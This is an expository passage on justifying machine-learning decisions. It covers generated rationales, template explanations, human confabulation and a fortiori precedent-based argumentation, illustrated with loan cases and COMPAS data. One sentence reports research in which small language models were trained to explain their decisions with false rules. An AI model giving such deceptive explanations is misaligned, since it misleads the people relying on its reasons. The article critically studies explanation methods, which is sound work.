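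Park and colleagues used the collections to train a system that answers a question about a picture, then writes a sentence justifying its answer and highlights part of the picture. When asked whether a meal was healthy, it answered no for one picture, citing a hot dog, and yes for another, citing vegetables. The first collection includes many pairs of similar pictures with different answers to the same question, which make it easier to catch a system that always gives the same reason.

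Human judges compared the system's sentences with sentences written by people, but only for cases where the system's answer was right. This leaves out wrong answers, for which a convincing justification could do the most harm. A system that has learned to support whatever answer it is given may also produce a fluent justification for a wrong one.

### Human language with the model's own numbers

Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, use human ways of discussing evidence but take the content from the model. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, they calculate two numbers for each input $i$:

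$$\text{effect}_i=\theta_i x_i,\qquad \text{importance}_i=\theta_i \bar{x}_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the input's weight, $x_i$ is its value in this case, and $\bar{x}_i$ is its average value among cases in the predicted class. Comparing the input's effect with its importance shows whether it contributed as much as it usually does. Suppose years at the same address have a weight of 2 and approved borrowers average 6 years, so the importance is 12. If the model approves someone who has just moved, the effect is zero, and the text would describe her address history as "missing evidence". An explanation that listed only the largest effects would omit this, although a loan officer might well want to know that the model approved her without that evidence.

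The sentences come from handwritten templates, with some background from Wikipedia, so the system doesn't learn from people's reasons. In the researchers' experiment, 33 people decided whether to buy stocks after seeing a model's predictions. They chose correctly 23.9 per cent of the time with the prediction alone, 29.1 per cent with the text, and 32.2 per cent with the text and a chart.

These are poor results for a choice between two options. The published accuracy figures imply that about 79 per cent of the stocks rose, so people would have done far better by buying all of them. Even with the text and chart, only 68 per cent of the stocks they bought rose. Much of the improvement may have occurred because the explanations made cautious people buy more often, so the experiment is weak evidence that people could tell good predictions from bad ones.

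### When people invent their reasons

Training a system on people's reasons assumes that those reasons are worth copying. But the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often cannot observe what caused their own judgements and give a plausible theory instead. In one of their experiments, shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality.

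Norvig later made a similar point about people's explanations, and the first Frogger study used it to defend rationales, on the grounds that if people accept invented reasons from each other, they may accept them from machines. But a system that learns from such reasons is one step further from the truth, because it applies a person's theory about herself to a machine that works differently.

People may also struggle to explain a skill they have learned from examples. Hegdé and Bart (2018), in *Making Expert Decisions Easier to Fathom*, trained people to sort unfamiliar computer-generated shapes into two categories, P and Q. The trainees learned from labelled examples without being given rules, much as a machine-learning model does, and took about 760 trials on average to become reliable. They then explained each decision in writing and rated how well the explanation accounted for it.

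Beginners who read the explanations without seeing the decisions did modestly better than chance. Explanations that pointed to a specific part of the shape helped more than general descriptions. One expert rated "P is smooth, dark and curvy" at 84 out of 100, but beginners who relied on it got every answer wrong. Experts tended to rate their explanations highly whether or not they helped, so a bank could not safely ask its loan officers to choose which of their own reasons to use for training.

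Experts also sometimes seemed to contradict each other. One wrote that the shadow on the right of the neck was dark for P and light for Q, while another described the shading around the neck as lighter for P. Both had classified the shape correctly. They may have been describing different examples, but a system trained on both explanations would have difficulty finding a consistent rule.

The beginners did even better when they saw only the experts' decisions, and adding explanations to the decisions brought no further improvement. When the researchers told them that the same material came from other beginners, their accuracy fell to chance. These results are tentative because this part of the study included only four beginners. The experiment tested whether the explanations were useful to others, not whether they described what had caused the experts' decisions.

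### Zerilli's case for ordinary reasons

Zerilli (2022) argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that people do not need a full account of a model to judge whether its decisions are justified. His first argument is that when a machine takes over a human official's job, people should normally hold it to the same standard of explanation as the official. If a council bans tall buildings, residents expect a reason, such as protecting local parks. Nobody asks for scans of the councillors' brains, even though a brain is at least as hard to understand as a neural network.

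His second argument depends on what makes a reason useful. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and goals to predict its behaviour more easily. A person can anticipate many of a chess program's moves by assuming it wants to win and knows the rules, without studying its code. Zerilli thinks an explanation is often good enough if it is short and lets people predict what the system will do in other cases.

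The Frogger rationales are short, but the researchers did not test whether they helped anyone predict a program's next move. "I moved right to avoid the car" would help people predict the program that avoids cars but mislead them about the program that moves right every third turn. Zerilli's argument therefore supports rationales only if they help people make correct predictions. Researchers could also test TED's reasons by asking people to use them to predict what the model would do if an applicant's income rose.

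Zerilli accepts that nobody may be able to measure how closely people's stated reasons match their motives. He sees no basis for thinking a trained model's reasons would be less reliable than people's, partly because such models are too simple to have hidden motives. That assumption about motives is reasonable for a credit model, though the company that supplies its explainer may still have something to hide. The assumption is less safe for language models, since Zhong and colleagues trained small ones to explain their decisions with false rules.

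Zerilli's standard also leads him to disagree with Rudin about explanations that cite race when the model uses age and criminal history. He concedes that these would be somewhat misleading, but thinks they would still be valuable if they predicted the scores accurately, because they would draw attention to a real correlation. This seems right for someone studying the system's effects on different groups. But a defendant who wants to challenge his own score needs to know which entries in his file produced it, and an explanation that cites race would direct him to the wrong ones.

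Zerilli allows exceptions where people need to know more, including when a reason is clear but they cannot tell how to interpret it. He gives the asthma rule as an example. It is short and predicts the model's estimates well, but a doctor could not safely act on it alone.

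## Justifying a decision by comparison with past cases

A bank can also defend a decision by showing that it treated similar applicants the same way. Judges do this when they follow precedents, earlier decisions that constrain later ones. Researchers in AI and law have turned this practice into formal rules, which some now use to justify the outputs of opaque models.

### How lawyers argue from precedent

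Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, take an example from American trade secrets law. Courts in this field weigh *factors*, which are facts that favour one side. Suppose a plaintiff won an earlier case in which the defendant had deceived her to get her secret and she had taken security measures. Both factors favoured her. Two others favoured the defendant: the information was available elsewhere, and she had disclosed it to outsiders.

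A new case has similar facts, except that the defendant bribed an employee instead of deceiving the plaintiff, and anyone could have learned the secret by taking the product apart. The plaintiff's lawyer cites the earlier case. The defendant's lawyer *distinguishes* it, arguing that there was no deception in the new case and that the secret could be learned from the product. The plaintiff's lawyer could reply that bribery is just as dishonest, and that taking a product apart is much like finding the information elsewhere. The defendant's lawyer may also cite a counterexample, a precedent that went the other way.

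Such arguments require judgement, but the philosopher John Horty identified a kind that does not. If a court has decided for one side, it should decide the same way in any case at least as strong for that side. Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori*, meaning "with even stronger reason". A new case is at least as strong for the plaintiff if it has every factor that favoured her in the precedent and no additional factor against her.

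Many facts are matters of degree. A *dimension* is a range of values, such as possible incomes, together with the direction that favours each outcome. Horty's rule compares a past case $F$ with a new case $G$ on every dimension $d$:

$$F\preceq_s G\iff F(d)\preceq_s G(d)\ \text{for every } d$$

The left side means that $G$ is at least as strong as $F$ for outcome $s$. If $F$ received that outcome, the precedent *forces* the same outcome for $G$.

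Horty called this the result model. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) describes another model he proposed, the reason model, in which each precedent includes the factors that the judge considered sufficient for the outcome. The data used to train most models contain outcomes but no such reasons. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers therefore use the result model to justify decisions.

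### Applying the rule to a loan

Suppose a bank once approved Carl, and now has to decide about Ana and Beth. Higher income favours approval and higher debt favours refusal. With amounts in thousands of pounds:

| | Income | Debt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | 40 | 5 | The bank approved him |
| Ana | 45 | 4 | Carl's case forces approval |
| Beth | 45 | 8 | Carl's case does not settle it |

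The bank approved Carl, so to be consistent it must also approve Ana, who earns more and owes less. Beth earns more than Carl but also owes £3,000 more, and his case does not show how much extra income makes up for that extra debt.

If the primary model refuses Ana, anyone with Carl's file can see that the two decisions conflict, without knowing how the model works. If Carl's is the only past case, the bank has no excuse, because it has no earlier refusal to cite.

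### An argument for the model's output

Prakken and Ratsma turned this kind of comparison into a post-hoc method. Their program needs the model's output, a record of past cases and the direction of each dimension. It then plays both sides of an argument:

1. The proponent, who defends the model's output, cites a past case with the same outcome and as few relevant differences as possible.
2. The opponent names the dimensions on which the new case is weaker than the cited one, or cites a past case with the opposite outcome.
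3. The proponent replies that the new case is stronger on other dimensions, which compensates. To answer a counterexample, the proponent argues that accepting this reply makes the cited case as good as identical to the new one.

The player who runs out of moves loses. If the model approves Beth, the proponent cites Carl's case, the opponent objects that Beth owes £3,000 more than Carl, and the proponent replies that she earns £5,000 more. The program cannot assess whether this reply is good, but it shows what the bank has to accept to justify the approval.

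The record also includes Dan, whom the bank refused when he earned £50,000 and owed £9,000. If the model had refused Beth, the proponent could have cited Dan. Beth owes £1,000 less than Dan but also earns £5,000 less. The proponent can therefore use the same record to justify either decision about her.

With Dan in the record, the proponent can win even if the model refuses Ana. She owes £5,000 less than Dan, but the proponent can reply that she also earns £5,000 less. Prakken and Ratsma designed the game so that the proponent of the model's output always wins if there is a suitable past case to cite. The proponent may even answer an objection by asserting that the differences don't matter. But the argument also shows that refusing Ana would make the record inconsistent, because the bank approved Carl, who was weaker on both dimensions.

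This design is also their answer to Rudin's objection that an explanatory model must sometimes disagree with the original. Their program makes no predictions of its own, so it cannot disagree. It builds an argument for whatever the model predicted and shows the assumptions that argument rests on. A reader therefore learns nothing from the model's side winning and has to judge those assumptions herself.

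### How often records contradict themselves

A past case is inconsistent if another past case forces the opposite outcome for it. To measure how common this is, van Woerkom and colleagues had to give every dimension a direction. They tried two automatic methods, one that correlates each input with the outcome separately and one that fits a logistic regression to all the inputs together. The share of consistent cases was:

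| Data | Cases | Separate correlations | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edible and poisonous mushrooms | 8,124 | 98.8% | 100% |
| University admissions | 500 | 80.2% | 91.2% |
| Phone customers who stayed or left | 7,010 | 59.2% | 95.6% |
| Claims for a fictional welfare benefit | 99,988 | 71.1% | 48.5% |
| COMPAS defendants | 5,873 | 8.1% | 8.1% |

Most of these data sets are at least partly invented, but the last describes real defendants and whether they reoffended within two years. A few people with surprising outcomes caused most of the contradictions. One was a 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences who reoffended. Under the a fortiori rule, everyone who looked at least as risky on every dimension should have reoffended too, but 2,296 of them did not. A 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences did not reoffend, and his case conflicts with those of 1,765 people who did.

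Courts don't decide whether people reoffend, so there is no reason for reoffending to follow precedent. To test this explanation, van Woerkom and colleagues kept only age and earlier offences in the data and replaced the outcomes with those of a short rule for judging risk. Consistency rose from 4.2 to 100 per cent.

The same distinction matters to a bank whose model learned from records of who repaid. Carl's approval is a precedent because the bank chose to approve him, whereas another borrower's default doesn't commit the bank to anything. A bank that wants to use precedents should therefore take them from its past decisions rather than from its repayment data.

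Human decisions are also less consistent than a short rule. In *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*, Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023) examined 6,000 US Supreme Court cases and found that they would have to delete 16.83 per cent of them to remove every contradiction. The figure for their COMPAS sample was 21.13 per cent. These percentages are not comparable with those in the table, because deleting one odd case can resolve thousands of conflicts.

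Some contradictions may be mistakes, but Peters and colleagues point out that others may arise because the data leave out details that influenced a decision. If a loan officer refused a stronger applicant than Carl because that applicant's employer was about to close, the record would look inconsistent even though she had a reason. A contradiction can therefore indicate missing context, but the program cannot supply it.

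Peters and colleagues made the method more robust by scoring the authority of each precedent $c$:

$$\alpha(c)=\frac{n_a}{n_a+n_d}$$

Of the cases at least as strong as $c$ for its outcome, including $c$ itself, $n_a$ received that outcome and $n_d$ received the opposite one. The score of $c$ is $n_a/(n_a + n_d)$, so if three cases agree and one disagrees, the score is 0.75. The recommended version combines this score with $n_a$ as a share of the whole record, so that unusual cases count for less. On the Supreme Court data, this reduced the number of conflicts involving the best available precedents from 62,600 to 16.

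The contradictions remain in the record, but the program avoids citing the cases that cause them. Courts don't determine authority by counting, and Peters and colleagues suggest that a later version could rank a supreme court's decisions above those of lower courts. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one precedent forces a decision for the plaintiff and another forces one for the defendant, so the facts alone leave the answer uncertain.

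### Testing the arguments

Prakken and Ratsma tried their method on the mushroom, admissions and phone customer data. With the full records, between 92 and 99.8 per cent of cases had a precedent with no relevant differences, so the program usually just cited a past case, with no differences to explain. It also had an average of 77 to 106 equally good precedents to choose from, so a lender could pick the most convenient one, as with feature scores.

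Finding such a precedent was sometimes poor evidence that the model was right. For phone customers, the program found a precedent for 96.9 per cent of a model's correct predictions and 93.5 per cent of its wrong ones. A missing precedent was a better sign of error for admissions, where the figures were 95.1 and 68.8 per cent.

In August 2026, Peters, Bex and Prakken tested whether the argument game could make the decisions itself in *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach*. The program played the game for both outcomes, and the proponent could no longer dismiss differences without grounds. It could claim that one dimension made up for another only if the first was much more important. The researchers judged importance from the SHAP scores of another model, so an opaque model was still part of the system.

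On the COMPAS data, the program could justify both outcomes for 86 to 97 per cent of people, depending on how the researchers used the SHAP scores. In those cases it chose the more common outcome. Its accuracy was 66 to 67 per cent, hardly better than the 65.6 per cent it would have got by always choosing that outcome.

The method did better when it could justify only one outcome. On those COMPAS cases it was right 74 to 75 per cent of the time, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for a random forest, but these cases made up only 3 to 14 per cent of the total. On admissions, it could justify exactly one outcome for 75 to 86 per cent of applicants. Peters and colleagues conclude that the method can work as a classifier for some data sets. They also call for a study of whether users understand its arguments, which neither this paper nor the earlier tests examined.

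### Similar cases without an argument

A simpler approach is to show people the past cases that most resemble theirs. Prakken and Ratsma describe a version called twin systems, developed by Kenny and Keane. It pairs a neural network with a program that finds the nearest neighbours of a new case in the same data. The program gets its weight for each input from the network, so two cases count as similar if they match on the inputs that most affect the network's output. This ties the examples more closely to the primary model than the argument game does, which uses only the model's output.

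However, similarity does not show whether a past applicant was stronger or weaker than the current one. Beth earns £45,000 and owes £8,000. Suppose the bank had approved one borrower with an income of £40,000 and a debt of £9,000, and another with £50,000 and £7,000. Both differ from Beth by £5,000 in income and £1,000 in debt, so they are equally similar to her. Having approved the poorer borrower, the bank must also approve Beth, but its approval of the richer one creates no such obligation, because he was a stronger applicant than she is. A letter that merely listed both as similar customers would not show this difference.

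*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) makes the related point that an explanation should ideally address why one outcome was reached instead of another, not just present similar cases. Prakken and Ratsma cite an experiment in which case-based explanations seemed to make decisions feel less just than other kinds of explanation did. They suggest that people may have understood the case-based ones better, which the experiment did not test.

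### What an applicant can do with a precedent

If a bank rejects Ana's application and tells her that her debt added 5 points to her estimated risk, she has little basis for contesting the decision. But if she knows that the bank approved Carl, a similar applicant, she can demand the same treatment without understanding the model. The bank must then approve her, identify a relevant difference between them, or admit that it was wrong to approve Carl. Feature scores don't give her this argument because they describe only the model, whereas Carl's approval is a decision the bank has already accepted.

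The bank's reasons for approving Carl may still be unknown, because an ordinary loan record doesn't include a rationale like those that researchers collected from people doing a task. The manager may have approved him because they knew each other.

Ana may also be unable to find Carl's file. Peters and colleagues encountered a similar problem in practice, where staff could use a trained model but, for privacy reasons, could not see its training data. They used the model's own earlier outputs as precedents instead. The precedents then include the model's mistakes, which Peters and colleagues consider an advantage because it brings the justification closer to the model. For an applicant it is a disadvantage, because no person has accepted those outcomes. If the model wrongly refused people like Ana last year, those refusals now count as support for refusing her.

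Relying on human records can perpetuate injustice too. Suppose the bank approved Carl, who is white, and refused a black applicant with a higher income and less debt. The two decisions contradict each other, and the method reveals the problem, unless race is a dimension whose direction favours white applicants. Leaving race out helps only when the bank has treated similar people differently. If the bank always undervalued part-time earnings, its record would be consistent and would support refusing the next part-time worker.

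Precedents also don't show how the model made its decision. Prakken and Ratsma accept that their explanation can "fully deviate from the way the prediction model works". The model might have refused Beth because of her postcode, while the program justified the refusal by citing Dan's income and debt.

This gap closes if the system uses precedents to make the decision. Peters and colleagues describe a system for identifying fraudulent web shops, which the Dutch police have implemented. It compares a shop with past cases, labels it fraudulent, honest or neither, and shows an analyst the precedent behind the label. An analyst who disagrees can correct the label and supply context by adding factors that the system lacked. However, precedent alone may be less accurate than simpler comparisons. Peters and colleagues cite a study of more than 30,000 Dutch medical assessments of fitness to drive,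 in which ordinary similarity matching did better.

### Choosing the dimensions

Before cases can be compared, someone has to decide which facts count and in which direction. Statistics can indicate a direction, but different statistics can indicate different ones. Van Woerkom and colleagues illustrated this with race, which they left out of their own COMPAS analysis. When they ranked racial groups by correlation with reoffending, white defendants ranked as the least likely to reoffend and Asian defendants were a little over halfway up. When they ranked the groups by reoffending rate, Asian defendants were lowest, at 28 per cent, and white defendants were a little over halfway up, at 40 per cent. Asian defendants made up only 0.4 per cent of the data, so their correlation had to be close to zero whatever their reoffending rate.

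Some facts do not always favour the same outcome. A fictional welfare benefit for pensioners visiting a spouse in hospital requires in-patients to be within a certain distance of the hospital and out-patients to be beyond it, so greater distance helps some claims and harms others. When van Woerkom and colleagues removed distance, type of patient and sex from both the data and the eligibility rule, every case became consistent. Blood pressure poses a similar problem, because very low and very high values can both be signs of illness.

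Using the data to decide which outcome a factor favors can also be dangerous. A hospital that relied on the old pneumonia records would count asthma as a reason to send a patient home. If it had ever sent home a patient without asthma, the a fortiori rule would require it to send home an otherwise identical patient with asthma.
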